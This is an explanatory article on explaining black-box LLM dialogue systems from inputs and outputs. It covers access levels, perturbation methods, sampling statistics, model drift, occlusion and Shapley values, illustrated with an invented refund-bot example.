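# Explaining black-box dialogue systems from their inputs and outputs: perturbation methods, surrogate models and their limits

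## What an outsider can query, and what an explanation is

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person by replying to their messages. Most current systems use a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies sell access to the strongest of these models over the internet but do not release their parameters, the numbers set in training. Such a model is a black box to people outside the company, who can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot inspect the computation in between.

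Explainable AI, the study of how people can understand the outputs of AI systems, includes methods that require access only to a system's inputs and outputs. An investigator can change part of the input and record what happens to the output. If a reply disappears when one sentence is removed, that sentence had some influence on it. The investigator can also use many recorded inputs and outputs to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box and is easier to study.

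Much of this work began with classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that free text is harder to explain because the output is long, varied and internally connected. Conversation adds another difficulty because the words a person types are only part of what the model receives.

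### What goes into a reply

When a customer types a message to a travel company's support bot, the company's software assembles a longer input around it. That input usually begins with a system prompt, which gives the company's standing instructions on matters such as the bot's tone and refund terms. The message history follows, including the bot's earlier turns. The software may also add documents retrieved by a search, results from tools such as a booking database, and stored memory (notes from earlier conversations). The model then produces its reply from this whole input.

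Commercial interfaces expose most of these parts as separate fields of a request. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes a field for the system instruction, a list of turns with the role "user" or "model", a list of tools and a place for tool results. Google Cloud defines retrieval as a tool that the model can call to reach external knowledge. In such a system, the retrieved documents depend partly on whether and how the model calls the tool, and editing the customer's message can also change them.

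How much of this an outsider can see or edit depends on how they reach the model. The table compares a customer using the chat window with a developer who sends requests directly to the model provider. Products differ, so the customer's column describes a typical case.

| Part | Customer in the chat window | Developer using the provider's interface |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden | Writes it; cannot see any text the provider may add |
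| User's messages | Sees and writes them | Sees and writes them |
| Bot's earlier turns | Sees them, cannot rewrite them | Sees them and can rewrite or invent them |
| Retrieved documents | Mostly hidden, sometimes cited | Sees and edits them if the developer's own software does the search |
| Tool results | Mostly hidden | Sees and edits them if the developer's own software runs the tool |
| Stored memory | Sometimes visible | Sees and edits the developer's own store |
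| Reply | Sees it | Sees it |

Investigators benefit from developer access because it lets them control the bot's earlier turns. Google Cloud provides the "model" role so that developers can insert messages from the model into a conversation. An investigator can use it to find out what would have followed if the bot had given a different answer two turns ago. A customer who wants to test this can only start again and hope for a similar conversation.

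Even developers cannot always read everything a model's API returns. Many recent models generate reasoning tokens, a working text that precedes the visible reply. OpenAI can return these tokens encrypted, so that a developer can pass them back in the next request but cannot read them. OpenAI also returns compacted history, a shortened replacement for a long conversation, as encrypted content.

Interfaces can also change an input before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, joins all the system messages and moves them to the start of the conversation. An investigator who moves a lone system instruction from the third turn to the fifth therefore sends the model the same input twice, and may conclude that position makes no difference. The layer also silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a request can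 succeed without doing what the investigator asked.

When a content filter in Google's interface blocks a reply, the content field is empty. The investigator then has to check the stated reason for stopping, or the blocked-content flag in the safety ratings, to learn that a filter rather than the model caused the missing reply. An investigator who ignores such hidden or partly hidden components can easily attribute their effects to the model.

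### Levels of access

The second limit is how much information comes back with a reply. Rezaee and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which need the model's internals; grey-box methods, which need its logits (the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities); and strict black-box methods, which need only text. For conversations, it helps to split the grey-box category in two, which gives four levels.

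With **text-only access**, the outsider can send messages and read replies but sees no probabilities. At the next level, the interface also returns the probability of each token the model chose. With **scoring access**, the outsider can also supply a reply and get the probability the model gives it. At the last level, the outsider has the model's parameters and can do all of the above as well as inspect the internal computation.

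The gap between the two middle levels is easy to overlook. A model assigns a probability to a whole reply *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input *x* and the tokens before it. Interfaces report logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

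Suppose the bot has written "you will get a full refund", and the investigator deletes the sentence about the customer's illness to see how much less likely that reply becomes. If the bot now writes an apology instead, the probabilities of the chosen tokens describe only the apology. Google Cloud's interface can list up to 20 leading candidates at each step, so the investigator may find "you" among the candidates for the first word, but will learn nothing about the five words that would have to follow. Scoring access would give the probability of the original reply directly.

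Provider documentation from late 2026 shows that access to the leading commercial models has narrowed. It was still widening in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, reported that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing with the two newer models. The answer on Google's developer forum was that this was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". However, Google Cloud's reference documentation, which is stronger evidence than a forum answer, still lists the fields.

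OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so an outsider can get only text from them, not probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that they can still return probabilities with reasoning switched off. But Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so probabilities obtained without reasoning describe a configuration that many of its users never encounter.

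OpenAI's older models are an alternative, but OpenAI is retiring some of them. A contributor to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, confirmed that a request for token probabilities worked with GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as that model's shutdown date, and OpenAI has set 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Anthropic's compatibility layer, the log-probability field is always empty. Anthropic recommends its native interface for full use of its models, but the compatibility documentation does not specify what that interface returns.

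Scoring access is rarer still. OpenAI's old completions endpoint had options to echo the prompt and to report log-probabilities. An investigator could put a reply in the prompt and use both options to score it, although OpenAI's *Create completion* does not state outright that echoed tokens carry probabilities. The reference names only three models for this endpoint, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002, and OpenAI scheduled all three for shutdown on 28 September 2026. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* documents the same two options, but the company mainly hosts models with published parameters, so an investigator could often download the model and score replies directly.

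For the strongest commercial models, then, an outsider mostly has to send the same conversation many times and count how often the reply comes back. The outsider has little control over the randomness. OpenAI's guide lists temperature, the setting that governs how freely a model departs from its most likely token, as unavailable under the same condition as the log-probabilities. According to a blog post by Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignore temperature. Even where the setting works, Google Cloud warns that a temperature of zero leaves a small amount of variation and that a fixed random seed does not guarantee identical replies.

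Researchers who develop black-box methods often work around all this by taking a model with published parameters and treating it as closed. Rezaee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in this way. Testing a method like this is cheap, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a much larger commercial system with reasoning, tools and filters around it.

### Three questions behind the word "explanation"

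When the support bot promises a refund, "why did it do that?" can mean at least three different things.

One kind of explanation identifies which parts of a conversation influenced a particular reply. Each sentence or turn gets a score, based on evidence from variants of that conversation. Rezaee and colleagues take this approach by selecting target sentences in a reply. They call the prompt sentences that contributed to those targets "antecedents" and the size of each contribution its "influence".

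An outsider can also ask what general rule describes the bot's replies over many conversations. The company's lawyers would want to know this. One such rule might be "the bot promises refunds to customers who mention a doctor", and it takes hundreds of varied conversations to support it. The rule can hold in most cases and still fail for the customer in question.

The remaining question is what mechanism, or internal computation, turns the input into the reply. Evidence from inputs and outputs alone is weakest on this question, because two systems could give identical replies to every message and compute them differently.

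People often confuse what influenced an output with how the model computed it, which can lead them to overstate what a method explains. Dong's announcement about log-probabilities described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". The feature reports how likely the chosen words and their closest alternatives were. An investigator can measure a sentence's influence by comparing these numbers with and without the sentence in the prompt, but the numbers do not show which computation produced them.

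### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is the extent to which an explanation matches what actually influences the system's output. Plausibility is the extent to which the explanation looks reasonable to a person, or to another model acting as judge. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose a customer asks the bot why it promised a refund, and the bot answers that the booking terms allow one. Most readers would find that answer plausible, but it is unfaithful if the bot makes the promise just as often after someone deletes the booking terms from its input and nothing else in the conversation conveys them. An explanation can also be implausible but faithful. Readers would find it absurd to attribute the promise mostly to a greeting, but that explanation would be faithful if the bot made the promise when the greeting was present and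 stopped making it when the greeting was removed.

The main objection to asking a model to explain itself is that its answer comes from the same process the investigator wants to check. Rezaee and colleagues argue that this makes self-explanations circular, and that they justify an output without isolating the inputs behind it. A self-explanation may well be correct, but its fluency is no evidence of that, so the investigator still has to change the input and observe the reply.

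Faithfulness is also separate from the quality of the reply. A faithful explanation can show that the bot promised a refund for a bad reason, and finding such cases is one of the main uses of these methods.

### The value function and an invented example

To compare influences, the investigator first divides the conversation into units, which are tokens, sentences or turns that are each changed as a whole. For any set *S* of units, the value function *v*(*S*) measures how strongly the system produces the reply under study when only the units in *S* remain and the rest of the request stays the same. The obvious choice of measure is the probability of the reply. An investigator with scoring access can get this probability in one request, while one with text-only access estimates it by counting how often the reply appears in repeated requests.

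The following example is invented, and no one measured its numbers on a real system. A support bot tells a customer "you will get a full refund". The conversation contains three units that might matter:

- A: the user is ill
- B: the user has travel insurance
- C: the user is a gold member

| Units kept, *S* | Probability of the reply, *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 |
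| C | 0.05 |
| A, B | 0.90 |
| A, C | 0.10 |
| B, C | 0.10 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 |

Three units give eight possible sets, few enough to list. Each additional unit doubles the number, so a conversation of 20 sentences has 1,048,576 sets, too many to query in practice.

With text-only access, even the small table takes many replies to fill in. With 100 replies for each set, the standard error is about 0.02 for a true probability of 0.05 and 0.03 for one of 0.10. Those two rows differ by 0.05, with a standard error of nearly 0.04, so an investigator could easily miss the difference. The jump from 0.10 to 0.90 would show up within a dozen replies. Methods such as occlusion and Shapley values condense such a table into one score for each unit.

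## Changing a conversation and scoring the change in the reply

The refund table gives *v*(*S*) for every set of units, but on a real system an investigator has to produce those values, which requires deciding how to remove a unit from a conversation and how to tell whether the reply has changed. Either decision can change a unit's score considerably.

An invented dialogue shows what can go wrong. A customer writes, "I need to cancel Friday's flight. I have pneumonia." The bot answers, "I'm sorry to hear that. Do you have travel insurance?" The customer replies, "Yes. I'm also a gold member," and the bot answers, "You will get a full refund." The customer's messages contain the three units from the earlier example: the illness (A), the insurance (B) and the gold membership (C).

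### Choosing the units

Tokens are the smallest possible units, but they often carry little meaning on their own. Rezaee and colleagues use sentences because a sentence is the smallest piece of text that expresses a complete thought. That reasoning fits "I have pneumonia" better than "Yes", because a complete thought in a conversation can span two turns, and "Yes" means nothing without the bot's question. An investigator can treat the question and its answer as one unit, but then won't learn whether the question mattered by itself.

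Testing whole turns takes less computation because there are fewer of them. However, the customer's second turn contains both the insurance and the gold membership, so a single score for that turn would not show that the membership has no effect.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that scores large units of text first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. For a text with 20 sentences of 15 words each, changing the sentences one at a time, and then the words of the top three, takes 65 altered inputs, compared with 300 for changing every word. However, a sentence can score low because two of its parts have opposite effects on the reply ("I have insurance, but it has expired"), and MExGen then doesn't score those parts separately.

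MExGen also lets the investigator leave some text out of the scoring, such as punctuation or the fixed wording of a template. In a dialogue system, the obvious text to leave out is the system prompt. But if the investigator never changes the prompt, the explanation cannot attribute the refund to it, even if a sentence in the prompt made the difference.

### Putting something in a unit's place

The table shows five ways to change the sentence about the illness.

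| Operation | What the model receives instead of "I have pneumonia." |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Placeholder | "[removed]" |
| Nearest-neighbour substitution | "I have bronchitis." |
| Paraphrase | "I've been diagnosed with pneumonia." |
| Generated variant | "I have a wedding to attend." |

Deletion works well for "I'm also a gold member", because the rest of the dialogue still reads naturally. It works less well for the illness, because the bot's next words, "I'm sorry to hear that", still imply that something bad has happened. The investigator could edit those words too, or let the bot write its turn again, but would then be changing more than one unit.

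Deleting the bot's question causes a worse problem, because the customer's "Yes" no longer answers anything. The model might treat it as confirmation of the cancellation, or ask what the customer means. If the model then promises the refund less often, the investigator cannot tell whether the question mattered or the model was responding to a garbled conversation. The edited dialogue is an off-distribution input, one unlike those the system was trained on or normally receives. Such inputs can also bias tests of whether an explanation is faithful.

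Even a clean deletion measures only the effect of removing information, which can differ from the effect of changing it. Deleting the exchange about insurance leaves the bot with no information about whether the customer is insured, while changing the customer's answer from "Yes" to "No" indicates that they are not. If the bot refuses refunds only to people who say they are uninsured, the deletion will have no effect, but the change to "No" will have a large one.

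A placeholder keeps the turns in place, which avoids the dangling "Yes". But it also adds text, and a model may reply to "[removed]" with a question about what the customer removed. Rezaee and colleagues warn that masking can shift the distribution of inputs a model receives, so they periodically collect fresh replies to masked prompts, which requires extra queries.

Nearest-neighbour substitution swaps a word for one close to it in meaning, so the sentence usually stays grammatical. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use it in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, for an auditing method described below. But the substitute often keeps most of the original word's information. If "bronchitis" replaces "pneumonia" and the bot still promises the customer a refund, "pneumonia" gets a low score, although the illness may matter a great deal. Other substitutes change too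 much. For a prompt about an executive accused of insider trading, Rauba and colleagues list "market manipulation", a different accusation, as a substitute for "trading", and "her" as a substitute for "his".

A paraphrase is meant to change only a sentence's wording and keep all its information, so it is useful as a control. If the bot's promise depends on whether the customer writes "I have pneumonia" or "I've been diagnosed with pneumonia", the investigator should be careful about attributing other changes in its replies to meaning. This paraphrase is imperfect, because "diagnosed" implies that a doctor was involved, and a refund policy might well require a doctor's note.

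Generated variants use a second language model to replace the deleted text with something that fits. The result usually reads well but adds new information. If a wedding replaces the customer's illness, a lower refund rate could reflect the missing illness or the mention of a wedding. Averaging over many variants reduces the influence of any one of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT, an older language model trained to predict missing words, and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. This result may not carry over to dialogue, because they tested summaries and questions about short passages, where deleting a sentence seldom removes the question that a reply answers.

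The best operation depends on the purpose. Deleting a piece of information or replacing it with a placeholder comes closest to testing what happens without it, while substituting synonyms or paraphrases mainly tests sensitivity to wording. A unit's "importance" score is therefore hard to interpret unless the operation that produced it is stated.

### Scoring a fixed reply

An investigator with scoring access can keep the original reply *y* fixed and ask how likely it is after each altered conversation *x*′. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the log-probability described earlier and divide it by the number of tokens *m*, so that long and short replies are comparable:

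score(*x*′) = (1/*m*) log P(*y* | *x*′)

They assume access to the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, because changing the input can make one of the original words drop out of a short list of the most likely candidates.

This score covers only one exact wording, so it doesn't count "We'll refund you in full", which would please the customer just as much. Dividing by length can also hide a large effect on a decisive word. If a change to the conversation cuts the probability of "full" from 0.9 to 0.09 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities alone, the average log-probability falls by 0.38 in a six-token reply but by only 0.04 in a 60-token reply.

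Using logarithms also changes the relative sizes of effects. In the refund table, adding B to A raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, while adding A to an empty set raises it from 0.05 to 0.10. The first rise is 16 times the second in probability, but only about three times in log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer logarithms partly because they tend to respond more linearly to changes in the input. A company that wants to know how many customers will receive the promise would do better with probabilities.

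### Scoring sampled replies

With text-only access, the investigator has to compare each new reply with the original. A common method is to convert both replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compute the cosine similarity between them. The investigator does not have to decide which feature of the reply matters, but the score can reflect the wrong one. "You will get a full refund" and "You will not get a full refund" differ by one word and can have similar embeddings, while an added apology can lower the similarity without changing the promise.

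Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare this score with several others. BERTScore matches individual words in the two replies using embeddings that depend on context. BARTScore is the average log-probability that a separate model assigns to the original reply when given the new one. Another option is to use a model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. Entailment is better suited to catching a "not", but it depends on direction. A promise of a full refund entails a promise of some refund, but not the reverse. Checking both directions helps, although the result still depends on the judging model and reveals little about tone.

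These scores can produce different explanations of the same output. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked input units by BERTScore and by a score based on a summarization model, the average rank correlation was 0.75 for summaries and 0.83 for question answering (1 would mean identical rankings). Rankings based on log-probability differed clearly from the others. Among the text-only scores, BERTScore came closest to the log-probability rankings on summaries and tied for closest on question answering. The models being explained had between 306 million and 20 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was a dialogue.

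In a user study with 88 machine learning practitioners at one company, participants judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on log-probability. The shares were 54.5% against 35.2% with one attribution method and 60.2% against 34.1% with another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access only to the text may sometimes involve no loss. That inference is too strong, because participants rated how well the explanations seemed to fit, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper partly acknowledges this in its limitations.

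For the refund case, it is simpler to ask whether each sampled reply promises a full refund. A person, a keyword rule or another model can answer yes or no, and *v*(*S*) is the share of yes answers. The investigator should write down in advance the question and how to count borderline replies, such as "You will get a full refund if you send a doctor's note."

Scoring a reply with a yes/no question ignores everything else about the reply, and the judge makes mistakes that more sampling cannot remove. Suppose the question is whether the reply makes a promise, and the judge mislabels 5% of the replies that do and 5% of those that don't. True promise rates of 0.05 and 0.10 would then be measured as 0.095 and 0.14. Both are too high, and the difference between them has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.045. Checking a random sample of the judge's labels by hand gives an estimate of this error.

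### How many replies are enough

Comparing one reply before a change with one reply after it shows very little, because the bot might have answered differently anyway. If the bot makes the promise with probability *p*, the share of *n* replies that contain it has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 20 replies and a probability of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.07, so an observed share of 0.80 would not be surprising.

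Samples of this size are too small to compare the smallest probabilities in the refund table. If the true probability of a refund promise is 0.05, 36% of samples would contain none, and if it is 0.10, 12% would.

A standard formula gives the number of replies needed in each condition to tell two probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

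Here *p̄* is the average of the two probabilities. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, the formula gives about 435 replies per condition. The conversation has only three units, but filling all eight rows of the refund table at that precision takes 3,480 replies.

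Testing many units also requires more replies per condition. If an investigator tests 20 sentences at the 5% level and none has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look influential, assuming the tests are independent. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends the Bonferroni correction as a default, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 sentences, the level for each test is 0.25%, and telling 0.10 from 0.05 takes about 830 replies per condition.

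An investigator can get by with fewer replies by collecting a few for every unit, then more for the units that look interesting. The second batch should be judged on its own. Adding replies until a result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate far above the stated significance level.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

In *Visualizing token importance*, Rauba and colleagues combine substitution, repeated sampling and a significance test in Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. The method needs only the model's text inputs and outputs, plus a separate embedding model. It gives each word in a prompt a score and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if changing the word had no effect.

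1. The program splits the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks, and notes where each one occurs.
2. GPT-4 suggests a few close substitutes for each word. The theory calls for the nearest neighbours in embedding space, but Rauba and colleagues found that GPT-4's synonyms worked better than an automatic list from an older word-embedding tool.
3. The model being audited answers the original prompt repeatedly, 40 times by default in the published code, and then answers each altered prompt as many times.
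4. An embedding model converts every reply into a list of numbers.
5. The program compares replies to the original prompt with one another, which shows how much they vary by chance. It also compares them with replies to the altered prompt.
6. From these comparisons it computes the energy distance, a measure of how far apart the two groups of replies lie.
7. A permutation test turns the distance into a p-value.
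8. The program averages the distances and the p-values over all the substitutes for a word and all the places where it occurs.

If *d* is the distance between two replies, the energy distance is

*E* = 2 × mean *d*(original, altered) − mean *d*(original, original) − mean *d*(altered, altered)

The paper's formula uses a similarity in place of *d*, which would reverse the sign, but the code uses cosine distance, which increases as similarity decreases.

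In the refund example, suppose that two replies have distance 0 if both promise a refund or neither does, and distance 1 otherwise. If the promise appears with probability *p* before the change and *q* after it, the formula reduces to 2(*p* − *q*)². *E* is then 1.28 for a fall from 0.90 to 0.10 and 0.005 for a fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The first fall in probability is 16 times as large as the second, but its energy distance is 256 times as large, so a heat map coloured by *E* makes moderate effects look negligible.

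If the substitution had no effect, the labels "original" and "altered" would be arbitrary. The permutation test therefore pools the 80 replies, shuffles them, divides them into two new groups of 40 and computes *E* again. It does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. It matters that the test shuffles replies rather than similarity scores. As Rauba and colleagues point out in the hypothesis-testing paper, the scores are correlated because each reply enters into many of them. Forty replies on each side yield 1,600 cross-comparisons, but these contain only 80 replies' worth of information.

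Averaging the p-values at the end is a weakness. If three substitutes give 0.01, 0.60 and 0.80, the average is 0.47, which hides the substitution that clearly changed the replies. An average of p-values also can't be interpreted in the usual way, where 0.05 means a 5% risk of a false alarm. Reporting each substitute separately and correcting for the number of tests would be safer.

The procedure also requires many replies when the prompt is long. At 40 replies per version, testing three substitutes for each of 50 different words requires 6,000 replies, plus 40 for the original message if the investigator reuses them in every comparison.

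Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method with two main examples. In a software contract, the words with the most influence included "agreement", "California" and "AI software", while "product" and "governed" had little. They conclude that this validates the model's behaviour. But the result shows only that the highlighted words match what a lawyer might expect, and a noisy method could produce such a match too. In a clinical note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as stability, but it could equally mean that the sample was too small. Highlighting would still have picked out these five words, because some words always score highest, whether or not their effects are significant.

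The paper also compares cosine distance with two other standard distances between embeddings, and all three gave similar word rankings. On three prompts, the rank correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few replies and settled as the number grew. Across seven models, the correlations between word rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The paper presents GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of closer agreement, but their correlation was only 0.14. Rauba and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that the method picks up real differences between models. Rankings that were mostly noise would also correlate weakly, and running the method twice on one model would help to separate the two explanations.

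The paper reports no benchmark comparison, on the grounds that the task is too new for one. It therefore provides no evidence that the procedure finds influential words more reliably than plain deletion.

In the hypothesis-testing paper, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a health question and tested whether the replies shifted. They expected medical roles to make no difference. Two of the eight roles had a significant effect with one measure of distance, but all eight did with energy distance, including every medical role. The results also varied with the embedding model. Three roles were significant with OpenAI's model and all eight with each of three alternatives. Whether a word appears to affect the reply can thus depend on the embedding model and the distance measure, so it makes sense to fix both in advance and to repeat the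 analysis with another pair.

Prompt length also mattered. No role had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens, and many conversations are longer than that. The roles may have lost their influence among so much other text, or the test may have lost the power to detect it. The hypothesis-testing paper takes a non-significant result to mean only that no shift in meaning was detectable with the chosen similarity score.

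### Randomness the investigator cannot switch off

Repeated sampling estimates how probable a reply is. Setting the temperature to zero should make the model always choose the most likely next token. Even if this worked perfectly, it would show only which reply those choices produce. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 for a refund promise would both usually look like "never", and a small change that moved the promise from just behind another reply to just ahead of it would look like a complete reversal.

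Several recent models do not support the temperature setting or ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, used OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. The gateway accepted a temperature of zero for OpenAI's reasoning models without reporting an error, although the setting had no effect. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model also accepts the parameter and ignores it. Without an error message, an investigator can easily mistake sampling noise for the effect of an edit.

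Even where the setting works, some variation remains, mainly because of the servers. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the explanation from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, on his blog. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. Batch size can affect how the computer rounds its arithmetic. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and one different token early in a reply can change everything after it.

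Log-probabilities can also vary even when the request is identical. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities of the first reply token fluctuated around a steady average. An investigator comparing two conversations by log-probability should therefore repeat each request and check that the difference between the conversations is larger than this fluctuation.

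### When the model changes during the study

A company can also change the system during an investigation. Suppose an investigator collects replies to the full conversation on Monday and replies to the conversation with the gold membership removed on Thursday. If the membership has no effect but an update on Wednesday lowers the refund rate from 0.90 to 0.70, the membership will appear to contribute 0.20.

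Outsiders have limited ways to rule this out. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation and interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned model names, but only five documented names that developers can pin to a fixed snapshot, and two published a central list showing which snapshot each general name currently refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive model versions. None of the nine published information that would let an outsider verify that the model they serve is the one the company evaluated. Pinning a version is still worthwhile, but changes to filters, system prompts or request routing can alter replies under the same model name, and fixing the random seed does not prevent any of these changes.

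The statistics used to compare replies before and after an edit to the input can also compare replies to the same input on different dates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames change detection as testing whether a model has the same parameters at two times, and weighs false alarms and missed changes against the cost of queries. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (separately served versions of models) every hour for more than four months, using one-token replies and a permutation test on their log-probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published parameters. The test also responds to new hardware or software, so a suspected change does not necessarily mean a new model.

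At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, against $146 for a method that compares sampled text. But it requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. For the rest, an investigator has to compare sampled text.

The simplest way to guard against a system update is to send the original and altered conversations in random order over the same period. An update then affects both conditions about equally and is much less likely to be mistaken for the effect of an edit. The investigator can also check for drift directly by repeating the original conversation at the start and end of the study, with enough replies each time. With 435 replies at each end, a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would be obvious, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would probably go unnoticed.

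## Scoring each part by leaving it out: occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion and Shapley values each reduce the eight rows of the refund table to one number per unit. Both give the gold membership a score of zero, but their scores for the illness and the insurance are quite different because the two methods measure different things.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, compares the whole conversation with the same conversation minus one unit. If *N* is the set of all units and *N* ∖ {*i*} is all of them except *i*, the score of unit *i* is

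occlusion(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ {*i*})

Leaving out the illness lowers the probability of the refund promise from 0.90 to 0.10, so the illness scores 0.80. The insurance also scores 0.80, and the membership scores 0.

These scores add up to 1.60, although adding all three units to an empty conversation raises the probability by only 0.85, from 0.05 to 0.90. The illness and the insurance have a large effect only together. Removing either one loses nearly all of that effect, so occlusion counts it twice. The score of 0.80 correctly measures how much less often the bot would make the promise if the customer left out the illness, but it can't be used as the illness's share of the 0.85 increase.

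Occlusion is cheap. A conversation of 20 sentences needs 21 values of *v*, one for the whole conversation and one for each removal.

Deletion can leave a garbled conversation, like the one with the dangling "Yes". Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over all the tokens that could have taken the original's place. Their score is the logarithm of a ratio, the reply's probability given the full prompt divided by its probability when the token is left open. To calculate the second probability, they try every token in the vocabulary at that position and weight each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt, according to the model. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the reply more likely. Part of the word "Passage" got a negative score in a question about the Cassini space probe. When Shilpika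 and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model's answer became more coherent.

The method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it can't be used on chatbots or commercial interfaces. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts and eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. The method also has the same weakness as substituting close synonyms. If the bot's next words are "I'm sorry to hear that", the tokens that fit best in place of "pneumonia" are mostly other illnesses.

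### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here, the players are the units of the conversation and the winnings are *v*. The investigator starts with no units, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much *v* changes with each addition. A unit's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Whatever the order, each unit goes back to its original place in the conversation.

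| Order of adding | Illness (A) adds | Insurance (B) adds | Membership (C) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |

Many orders involve the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set *S* of units already present when *i* enters. With *n* units in total,

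φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*. For the illness, it is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when *S* is the insurance or the membership alone, and 1/3 when *S* contains both. This gives 0.05/3 + 0.80/6 + 0.05/6 + 0.80/3 = 0.425, as in the table.

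The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *SAVOIR* (2026), which uses Shapley values to reward individual utterances when training a dialogue agent, lists them as follows:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. In the refund example, 0.425 + 0.425 + 0 = 0.85.
- Symmetry: two units that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
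- Null player: a unit that never changes *v* scores zero.
- Additivity: if *v* is the sum of two value functions, a unit's score is the sum of its scores under each. An investigator who measures "refund to the card" and "refund as a voucher" separately can therefore add the results.

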